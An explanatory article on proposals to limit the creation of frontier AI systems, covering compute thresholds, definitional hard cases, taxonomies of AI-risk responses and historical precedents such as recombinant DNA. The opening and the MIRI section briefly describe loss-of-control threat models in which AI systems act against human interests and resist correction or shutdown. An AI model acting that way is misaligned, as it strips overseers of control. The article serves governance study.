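# Limiting the creation of new AI systems as a response to AI risk

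## What counts as limiting the creation of AI systems

Supporters of limiting the creation of AI systems want governments or companies to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence by restricting which systems anyone builds. Most other responses to these risks start from a system that exists, or soon will, and try to make it safe, control who uses it or prepare society for its effects. Proposals to limit creation range from a short pause in one country to a treaty meant to last decades. Nearly all of them concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

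Supporters worry about three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The second is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a capable system to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The third is that AI could change work, politics and warfare faster than institutions can adjust, especially if AI systems began to design and train their successors with little human help (recursive self-improvement). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, groups emerging risks similarly, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks.

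### How a frontier model comes to exist

Developers of frontier models need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres with their own large power supplies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies.

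Developers then collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and pretraining starts. The model is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called parameters or weights set the strengths of the connections between them. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its prediction errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but often doesn't respond to users appropriately. In post-training, developers refine the base model by fine-tuning it on selected examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage also teaches current models to work through long chains of reasoning.

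Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Developers turn this model into a product by adding an interface, filters, web access and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the resulting system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. A company can deploy a system to the public or only to its own staff. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access. Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. The chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it at once. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) repeats an estimate of "millions" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

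The usual measure of all this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The near-identical FLOPS is a speed, operations per second, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out. The two are related simply:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

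An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. A hundred thousand of them running at 35% of that speed for 90 days would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to figures Our World in Data published in December 2026. The compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, though about half of those models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

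These totals cover pretraining and fine-tuning of a single model. They leave out the work that made the run possible, including smaller trial runs, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. A rule that counts only the final run would therefore leave out most of these companies' R&D compute spending.

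An authority could interrupt this sequence at many points. It could restrict the manufacture or sale of chips, refuse a site for a data centre, or forbid certain lines of research. It could also require approval before a training run starts, stop a run halfway, or bar further post-training. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips with built-in limits on computation, backed by a chip registry and export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which larger runs would need written approval from inspectors before they begin, and an international body could suspend a run that showed worrying capabilities. (Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks; the treaty's legal definition is different.) Anything an authority does after post-training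 applies to a model that already exists.

### The definition, and its neighbours

A creation limit is any rule or commitment that restricts which AI systems people may build, as opposed to how they release or use finished ones. A rule is a creation limit if a company could break it just by training a model, even if the company kept the weights secure and never ran the model.

Many existing rules that mention training compute do not count as limits on creating AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model's training compute crosses a certain threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on duties such as evaluation and incident reporting, but may still build the model.

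Several companies have released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A limit on creation would address this risk by preventing anyone from training such a model. Other responses allow the model to be trained. A release limit keeps its weights off the internet, an access limit admits only vetted customers, and a limit on use makes it a crime to ask for the instructions. Safe design means training the model to refuse such requests. Oversight of the finished system means filters, logs and people who watch for abuse. Social adaptation leaves the model unchanged and strengthens society's defenses, with better disease surveillance and faster vaccines.

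Safe design comes closest to counting as a creation limit. A company that makes its model safer isn't limiting creation, but a law that forbids training until the developer has proved safety is a conditional creation limit, and its strictness depends on how hard the proof is. A licensing requirement is also a conditional limit. Even if the authority approves every application, the rule still counts as a creation limit under the vault test, though a very weak one.

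### Four dimensions

Limits on creating AI systems vary in how much they cover, and even far-reaching proposals allow some new systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global "Halt" to dangerous AI development that would still allow narrow systems for problems in biology and medicine. The range of permitted systems is expected to grow as understanding improves.

Limits also differ in how they end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limit by a step, from a termination condition, which ends it permanently. A limit can have a fixed end date, either kind of condition, or none of these. The distinction between permanent and temporary limits is not sharp, because a condition may take decades to meet. For example, the draft treaty's possible conditions for lifting restrictions include a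 research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), and nobody can say when that condition would be met.

A limit can be voluntary for one party and compulsory for another. A state joins a treaty by choice, but the companies on its territory then have to comply. A company that only promises not to train a certain model can take the promise back.

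Finally, limits differ in geographic reach. A national limit binds only those within reach of one government, so its effect depends on how much of the world's AI computing power is in that country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of this computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accordingly treats a short American pause as possible without foreign partners, but a long halt as requiring worldwide enforcement.

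Any of the six main forms can be national or international. They differ along the other dimensions as follows.

| Form | What it is | Total or partial | Permanent or temporary | Voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Giving up a technology, or a branch of it | Either | No planned date of return | Either |
| Moratorium | A halt that an authority imposes on an activity | Either | Until a date or a condition | Compulsory |
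| Pause | A temporary stop in development | Either | Temporary | Either |
| Pacing | Deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping | Partial | Either | Either |
| Compute cap | A ceiling on the training compute of any one model | Partial | Either | Usually compulsory |
| Capability ban | A prohibition defined by what a system can do | Partial | Either | Usually compulsory |

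A proposal can combine these forms. The draft treaty imposes a moratorium through a compute cap and also prohibits some research, because a cap alone does not stop progress. As Finke also points out, better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under the cap. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held for four years, a developer at the cap could build a model that would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start. A capability ban instead limits what a system can do, regardless of how it is built.

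### Hard cases

A limit on creating AI systems needs a legal definition of when a new system has been created, and a poor definition can make the limit ineffective. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws whose terms stop matching the danger they were meant to address. American export controls of the 1990s, for example, defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers overtook it. Five cases make it similarly hard to define a new AI system.

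**Fine-tuning an existing model.** Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so in the literal sense it creates a new model every time. A regulator who used that definition would have too many models to oversee. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the public repository Hugging Face lists over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, and that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining. But if a regulator ignored fine-tuning altogether, a developer could train a model to just below a cap and then continue training it under the name of fine-tuning.

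Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on published scaling data, in which 14.4% more compute cuts a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest gain distinguishable from random variation. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model using more than one third of its original training compute becomes the provider of a new model. But the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that this test applies only to outsiders, and that further training by the original developer always belongs to the same model's life cycle. This exemption would seriously weaken a creation limit, which is meant to bind the original developers, though it may be sensible for allocating documentation duties. The draft treaty avoids the problem by setting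 a separate, lower ceiling on further training of existing models, whoever does it.

Fine-tuning should count as creating a new system when it adds substantial general capability. The compute it uses, as a share of pretraining compute, can serve as a rough proxy, but only a rough one, since Pistillo and Villalobos mention one method that sharply improved a model's performance with between 0.1% and 1% of its pretraining compute.

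**Training a small model on a large one's outputs**, which developers call distillation, clearly creates a new system, because the small model's weights did not exist before. The small "student" inherits abilities that the large "teacher" acquired through expensive training, but the student's own training run looks harmless. Pistillo and Villalobos find that distillation can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold, and they recommend that regulators adjust their compute counts to match. Distillation can also happen against the wishes of the teacher's owner. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Because a student needs a teacher, distillation spreads advanced capabilities without directly extending the frontier, and a limit that stops the teacher from being built also stops its students. Once the teacher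 exists, a regulator has to monitor access to it as well as count training operations.

**Giving an old model more computing time or better tools** changes no weights, but it may let the model do things it could not do before. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in the compute spent on running a model is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷. Many techniques stop improving performance well before that point, though developers have been raising the limit quickly. Tools add to the effect. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that when software around a model gives it memory, a plan and access to other programs, the capability lies in that software as much as in the model.

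By the definition above, nobody has created a new model, although someone may well have assembled a new system in the product sense. The draft treaty also excludes methods, such as prompting, that do not change the weights. This is the most awkward of the five cases for a regulator. Ord describes compute thresholds as an attempt to regulate dangerous objects. A rule that also counted running time would have to regulate how people use those objects, which would mean supervising customers and data centres continuously. A regulator who wants to limit only creation can only set the compute threshold lower in advance, to allow for what users will later get models below it to do.

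It is also easy to move from using a system back to creating one. DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo Zero by having a model search many moves ahead, training the model to predict the results of that search, and repeating the cycle. The search counts as use, but each round of training counts as creation.

Running a million copies of a model doesn't create a new AI system, because each copy has the same weights as the original. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, nonetheless listed an unmodified copy among the "derivatives" of a regulated model. The drafters had a reason to care about copies, because their number largely determines how much a new model affects the world on its first day, whether it is looking for software flaws or doing office work. But a rule on copies limits deployment. A limit on creation can affect the number of copies only if it applies before the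 original exists.

**Refusing permission for a data centre.** In November 2026, Belgian authorities halted work on a nearly finished Google data centre at Farciennes after its amended permit was revoked (Linford, 2026, *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI*). In such a case no system has been created, but it is hard to say that any particular one has been prevented. Data centres run finished models as well as training new ones, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. A developer refused one site can also rent capacity at another. A refusal over planning law, water or noise may slow AI down, but it does not distinguish between systems that people may build and systems they may not. It becomes a creation limit when permission depends on what the site will train, for example if a government permits data centres that only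 run existing models and rejects those meant for training above a cap. Because the same chips can both train and run models, officials would have to keep checking how the site was used after it opened.

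## Where the option appears in classifications of responses to AI risk

Researchers have been sorting proposals for dealing with AI risk since the early 2010s, and most of their lists include some limit on which systems people may build. Some authors dismiss this option in a page, some mention it in half a dozen places without comment, and one group considers it the only acceptable course. The authors disagree, but they also set out to answer different questions. For example, a list of ways to make a model safe has no obvious place for the suggestion that nobody should train it.

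### Society, outside constraints and design

The oldest of these classifications concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015; earlier version published as a report in 2013) collects proposals for preventing a catastrophe caused by an AGI that acts against its makers' intentions, and sorts them by where the protection comes from. Societal proposals change what people and institutions do. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to a sealed-off computer. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's design, such as a method for learning human values.

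The societal proposals include integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up, and "relinquish technology". The paper spends about one of its 33 pages on relinquishment. It traces the idea to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who wanted to declare "war to the death" on machines, and mentions Bill Joy, who suggested giving up at least some AGI research. It then divides relinquishment into two kinds.

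The "outlaw AGI" category includes a proposal by Weng and colleagues to ban AGI either permanently or until society has found a way to reconcile human-centred values with those of a world shared with robots. Bill McKibben, writing mainly about genetic engineering, also wanted AGI research to stop. James Hughes argued that a ban would only move the research to other countries, and that nobody could draw a clear line between safe and dangerous work. Hugo de Garis expected the disagreement over whether to build AGI to end in open warfare.

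Under "restrict hardware", the survey cites Anthony Berglas's proposal to outlaw the production of more powerful computers, make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. According to the survey, Berglas later said he no longer believed this could work. Gwern Branwen observed that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive factories, which are easy to regulate and impossible to build in secret. This short passage is the part of the survey closest to today's proposals for compute caps.

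Sotala and Yampolskiy write that relinquishment has most of the problems of regulation, but to a greater extent. They know of no general, multi-use technology that people have given up for good, and see no theoretical reason to expect success in future. They therefore don't consider relinquishment "a viable class of proposals".

The historical argument for this verdict is about giving up a technology *for good*, so it has little bearing on a ban that ends when a condition is met, although the rejected proposals include Weng and colleagues' temporary version. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe regulation as an attempt "to limit the kinds of AGIs that will be created". By the definition above, some of what they call regulation is therefore a creation limit too. They generally favour regulation, though they don't know which rules would work best, and they think an AGI arms race would be one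 of the worst possible outcomes. Regulation is among their most promising options for the medium term, along with merging with machines, confinement, AGIs that only answer questions, and AGIs with deliberately weakened motivation. For the long term they prefer value learning and human-like designs. They thus reject the creation limits they discuss under "relinquish technology" but support some that they classify as regulation.

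Some of the survey's reasons for doubt are also out of date. It lists as one obstacle to regulation that a country could develop AGI in secret more easily than nuclear weapons, because AGI would need much less infrastructure. Training a frontier model now takes data centres so large that they are hard to hide. The survey does acknowledge that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Two of its other obstacles remain. A single country that refuses to cooperate could still defeat the effort, and nobody has found a clear boundary between AGI and narrower AI.

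The next large review, published three years later, leaves out relinquishment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as its predecessor but organises the field by technical problem. The main problems are giving an AGI the right goals, making sure it keeps them, getting it to accept correction, securing it against attackers, letting it learn without fatal mistakes, understanding its decisions, and dealing with its consequences for society. The review presents design ideas for all of these except the last.

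The paper spends about one of its eight pages on policy and doesn't discuss a ban or a pause. It reports a call for a global regulatory body, the worry that regulation would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and Seth Baum's argument that outside rules could lead researchers to look for ways around them. It adds that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist.

The closest the review comes to a creation limit is Eric Drexler's argument that a collection of specialised AI tools could together reach superhuman intelligence without including any agent that makes long-term plans. Everitt and colleagues note that leaving out such agents might avoid some safety problems. A law against building them would be a partial creation limit, but Everitt and colleagues present Drexler's idea as an alternative view of what AGI might look like, alongside the objection that competing organisations would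 be strongly tempted to build the agents anyway. They take no position on whether anyone should forbid them.

### Actors and their levers

By 2023 there was far more research to classify. In *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas (2023) reviewed research on governing advanced AI and divided it into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. He organised the options by actor and listed each actor's "levers", the tools it could use to influence how AI develops.

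Creation limits appear under almost every kind of actor:

- A developer's board can have the authority to pause research.
- Companies can agree to pause together when an evaluation gives a worrying result.
- Scientists can declare a temporary moratorium on their own work.
- Chip makers can build performance caps or shutdown mechanisms into their products.
- Legislatures can pass bans or moratoria, or require licences.
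- Governments can withdraw funding from dangerous lines of research, or make each stage of the work depend on a review.
- International bodies can host negotiations on arms control and non-proliferation.

This arrangement shows more systematically than either earlier review who could act. But a reader who wants to assess limits on creation as one option has to gather the relevant measures from across the list. These range in strength from a pause that a company's board can reverse at its next meeting to a legislature's ban that binds every company in the country.

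The option is easier to find in the part on recommendations. Maas sorts proposals for new policies, laws and institutions into nine groups, and pauses come first. This group includes coordinated pauses by developers who find hazardous capabilities, a temporary halt to training above a certain threshold, and moratoria on some forms of advanced AI. The moratoria may be permanent, although the group's heading refers to temporary pauses. Licensing is the second group, and a treaty for a global compute cap appears much further down, among multilateral agreements. The order isn't a ranking. Maas says he presents the proposals without comparing or prioritising them, and he gives no verdict on any of them. He also estimates that the review covers at best about 70% of the work on many of these questions, and says that research on concrete proposals was less organised than research on the problem itself.

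### Steps on the way to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies responses by which step they interrupt in a chain of events: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and further damage follows. The paper calls measures at the first two steps capability-modifying. Measures at the last three steps are adaptation, which takes as given what AI can do and who has it.

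In one example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, gains access to the company's files and sells them to a foreign state. The company could have made its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), trained them to recognise such emails (defence), or planted misleading documents among the real ones (remedy). These measures all leave the model unchanged, whereas a creation limit would apply earlier, before there was a model to misuse.

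Limits on creating AI systems therefore fit naturally into the scheme, but it covers them only briefly. Its short list of "development interventions" includes companies refraining from developing systems with certain potentially harmful capabilities, alongside training models to refuse harmful requests and making their outputs easier to identify as AI-generated. The category thus includes both not building a system and building it more safely.

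Bernardi and colleagues also argue that capability-modifying measures will become less feasible as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that restricted all models above a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more and more small developers, and perhaps one day private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable.

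This is a serious problem for a permanent limit at a fixed level. It is less serious for rules that follow the frontier, because only a few companies can afford to compete there. The paper accepts that measures based on relative performance may remain feasible. But such a rule would eventually let small developers build what only the largest could build before, so its supporters would still need adaptation for the systems that fall outside it.

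The paper gives two further arguments for adaptation, which have opposite implications for creation limits. The first is that safeguards fail. Small teams with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, users find ways around them, and weights leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta offered the model to researchers. This weakens the case for relying on safe design or restricted access, but if anything it strengthens the case for not building a dangerous model, since a model that was never built can't be stolen. The second argument is that capability-modifying measures block good uses along with bad ones. A filter on virology questions hinders some students and scientists, whereas a creation limit prevents all of the model's good uses.

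None of the paper's nine recommendations would limit the creation of new AI systems. The closest is staged release, in which a company makes a finished system available step by step so that society has time to prepare. However, the paper treats adaptation as a complement to capability-modifying measures and doesn't suggest replacing them. It likens the two to adaptation and mitigation in climate policy, where not building a system corresponds to not emitting carbon dioxide.

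### What a developer can do

The largest collection of responses comes from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, took 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic papers and California's SB 1047, and extracted 831 separate measures. They tried several ways of sorting them, including by actor, by the risk addressed and by stage of risk management. They settled on a combination of the stage in a system's life and whether a measure targets the technology or the people around it. This produced four categories with 23 subcategories:

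- governance and oversight (248 measures)
- technical and security (101)
- operational processes, such as testing and monitoring (295)
- transparency and accountability (171)

The remaining 16 measures didn't fit anywhere.

Most of these measures are things a developer can do to its own model or within its own organisation, but the list also includes limits on building models. These fall under the governance subcategory "safety decision frameworks", which covers commitments that constrain decisions about developing models and scaling up their capabilities. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives "capability ceilings" as an example. A company with such a ceiling has promised not to build models above it, which is a voluntary creation limit. Another example, "deployment pause triggers", only affects release.

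The subcategory contains 31 measures, about 4% of the total, drawn from 11 of the 13 documents. The true number of creation limits is probably lower, because the subcategory also includes rules on deployment and on how to divide resources between safety and capabilities. Testing and auditing has 127 measures. Model alignment has only nine, which doesn't mean that researchers have ignored it. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of entries doesn't necessarily show how important a measure is, and they don't assess how well any of the measures work.

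Companies' own policies also contain limits of this kind, usually as promises to stop developing a model under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine elements that recur in these policies. One is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the company has suitable protections in place.

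The MIT taxonomy has no category for limits imposed from outside, such as bans, moratoria or treaties, and nor is any of its 23 subcategories for them. This is because the researchers wanted to organise measures "that organizations could implement", as they wrote in an earlier account of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). They also wrote that they lacked an understanding of what other actors, such as regulators, could do. Laws enter the database as lists of duties for developers. SB 1047 contributed ten measures, all of which fitted into the four categories. Of the 16 measures that didn't fit, only one is addressed to governments, a suggestion that they set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.

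### What states might do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, classifies possible futures instead of individual measures. MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in April 2026, describes four courses that governments could take as AI advances:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and then probably use them.
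- **US National Project.** The American government races to build superintelligence before anyone else and to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Governments leave most decisions to the companies, roughly as they did in April 2026.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries keep each other's AI projects in check by threatening to sabotage them, or by doing it.

The four courses differ mainly in who controls AI development and whether it continues, so a halt is one of the main alternatives. It also gets the most detailed treatment. MIRI separates the off switch from the halt because countries could start building the switch without agreeing to a halt. The threat of sabotage could also keep powerful systems from being built, but a threat is neither a rule nor a commitment, so it isn't a creation limit as defined above. It becomes one if the rivals later sign agreements that restrict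 each other's AI infrastructure, which the summary mentions as a possibility.

MIRI's governance team judges each course by four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and a lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order. The team concludes that only the halt avoids unacceptable risk, and recommends starting with the off switch if a halt isn't yet politically possible. Sotala worked at MIRI when he and Yampolskiy called relinquishment unviable, but they were asking whether giving up AGI could work. The governance team asked which course would be safe enough if countries managed to follow it.

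MIRI's ranking depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. MIRI considers it the default outcome of current methods, and on that assumption any course that lets companies or governments continue towards superintelligence fails, whatever its other merits. Someone who thinks loss of control unlikely would have to compare the remaining dangers, which differ less from one course to another. In its summary, MIRI says that the light-touch course may carry slightly less risk of war and authoritarianism than a national project. It also acknowledges that a halt would concentrate some control over AI in fewer hands, but thinks the risk of authoritarianism would be relatively low if countries built the off switch together.

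### How the sorting affects what is visible

The table compares the six classifications.

| Classification | Divides responses by | Main categories | Where creation limits fall | Space they get | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013, 2015) | Where the protection comes from | Societal proposals, external constraints, internal design | "Relinquish technology" and part of "regulate research", both societal | About 1 page of 33 for relinquishment | Relinquishment not viable, regulation generally supported |
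| Everitt and colleagues (2018) | Technical problem | Seven main safety problems, with design ideas for six | No category; closest is avoiding goal-driven agents | A few sentences | None |
| Maas (2023) | Purpose of the research, then actor | Problems, options, recommendations | Levers of most actors; first group of new policies | Short entries in many places | None |
| Bernardi and colleagues (2024) | Step in the chain leading to harm | Capability-modifying measures, adaptation | Development interventions | One example | Capability-modifying measures less feasible over time, and insufficient alone |
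| Saeri and colleagues (2025) | Stage of a system's life, and whether the target is technology or people | Governance, technical, operational, transparency | Safety decision frameworks, under governance | Some of 31 measures, out of 831 | None |
| MIRI (2025, summary 2026) | What states do about AI development | Halt, national project, light touch, sabotage | Off Switch and Halt | The most detailed of the four | The only acceptable course |

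How a classification divides the field determines whether it includes limits on creating AI systems and which other responses appear alongside them. For example, a law forbidding a country's companies to train any model above a certain size would fit among the levers of legislatures in Maas's review, and Bernardi and colleagues would call it a development intervention. Sotala and Yampolskiy could have put it under regulation, which they supported, or under relinquishment, which they rejected. The MIT database could record only what the law requires of a developer. For MIRI, a halt in one country is at most a step towards a global one.

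Giving creation limits a separate heading makes them easier to find, but also easier to accept or reject as a group. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismiss permanent bans, temporary bans and hardware limits together, with an argument that applies mainly to permanent bans. Maas treats the different forms separately, but doesn't say which would work.

Sorting the same material in several ways can avoid part of this problem. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes how researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology classified over 1,000 governance documents separately by risk, actor, industry sector, stage in the life of an AI system, and legislative status. A reader interested in limits on creating AI systems could start with documents on the development stage, then see which actors a rule binds and whether it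 is already law.

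## Giving up a technology altogether, and the precedents

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment largely because they knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. The idea is much older than AI. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler likened the improvement of machines to evolution and predicted that they would one day keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. He wanted people to destroy every machine at once, and said that anyone who called this impossible only proved that human servitude had already begun. Butler was half joking, but he made the serious point that the more a society depends on a technology, the harder it is to give up.

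### Joy's argument

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern case for giving up a technology altogether in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). The essay discussed robotics (including intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule.

1. The products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a self-copying robot or microbe can multiply out of control.
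2. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require mainly knowledge, so individuals or small groups could use them to cause mass destruction.
3. Companies develop them for profit, and competition keeps the work going even without a war or an enemy.
4. There is little time. Joy expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030, and thought an intelligent robot might be possible by then. It could go on to make improved copies of itself.
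5. Defences would fail. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind. A protective shield of nanomachines, which Eric Drexler had proposed, might attack the living world as an autoimmune disease attacks the body.
6. The only realistic option left is "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy thought a technology could be given up altogether because the United States had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons. American leaders had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Joy admitted that compliance would be hard to check, especially where a forbidden activity closely resembles a permitted one. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and scientists willing to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

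Joy feared these technologies because a small group would need only knowledge to use them. That is also a reason to doubt that anyone could ban them, since inspectors would have very little to look for. Frontier AI is different because it needs data centres, which are hard to hide. A ban on it is therefore easier to enforce, and individuals are less of a danger than Joy feared, at least until someone copies a finished model.

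### The replies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that Joy wanted to give up too much. The same research produces the benefits and the dangers, so abandoning biotechnology would also mean abandoning cancer treatments. Nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation in many industries, so there was no central project to cancel. A country that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide", and a broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving it to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

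Kurzweil instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs but not the whole field. One example was a proposed guideline against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying devices that contain their own copying instructions, so that permitted devices would have to get those instructions from a secure central server.

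Others objected to relinquishment of any kind. In an interview that the Foresight Institute excerpted as *Merkle to ACM*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle said that a 99.99% effective ban merely leaves the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called it a fantasy to expect six billion people to comply voluntarily and found the idea of forcing them frightening. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. He pointed out in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance.

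Whether a ban drives work underground depends on how easily people can hide it, and gene splicing is much easier to hide than frontier AI training. Merkle's objection depends on one violator being able to do all the harm, which is true of only some technologies. Dertouzos's point is a stronger argument against giving up a technology permanently than against waiting to learn more. Kurzweil's own position has held up best. Compute caps and capability bans are fine-grained in his sense because they leave most AI work unrestricted.

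### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment that combined DNA from different organisms. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had little data and were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg emphasised that a wide variety of other experiments could continue.

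Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 that matched precautions to risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Because the NIH paid for most of this research, it could enforce the rules by withholding money.

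Commercial interests soon put pressure on the rules. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) recounts that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reported that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, despite earlier fears. He credited this success partly to timing, since scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form. He doubted that the same approach would work on issues where people have strong economic interests.

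### Human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, many countries banned cloning to produce a child. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol for signature in 1998, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. Neither provides for laboratory inspections. Most of the bans have no end date, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

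The ban on human cloning is weak evidence that bans work, because few people want a clone. Infertile couples can use IVF or donors. Early cloning was also very unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed embryos.

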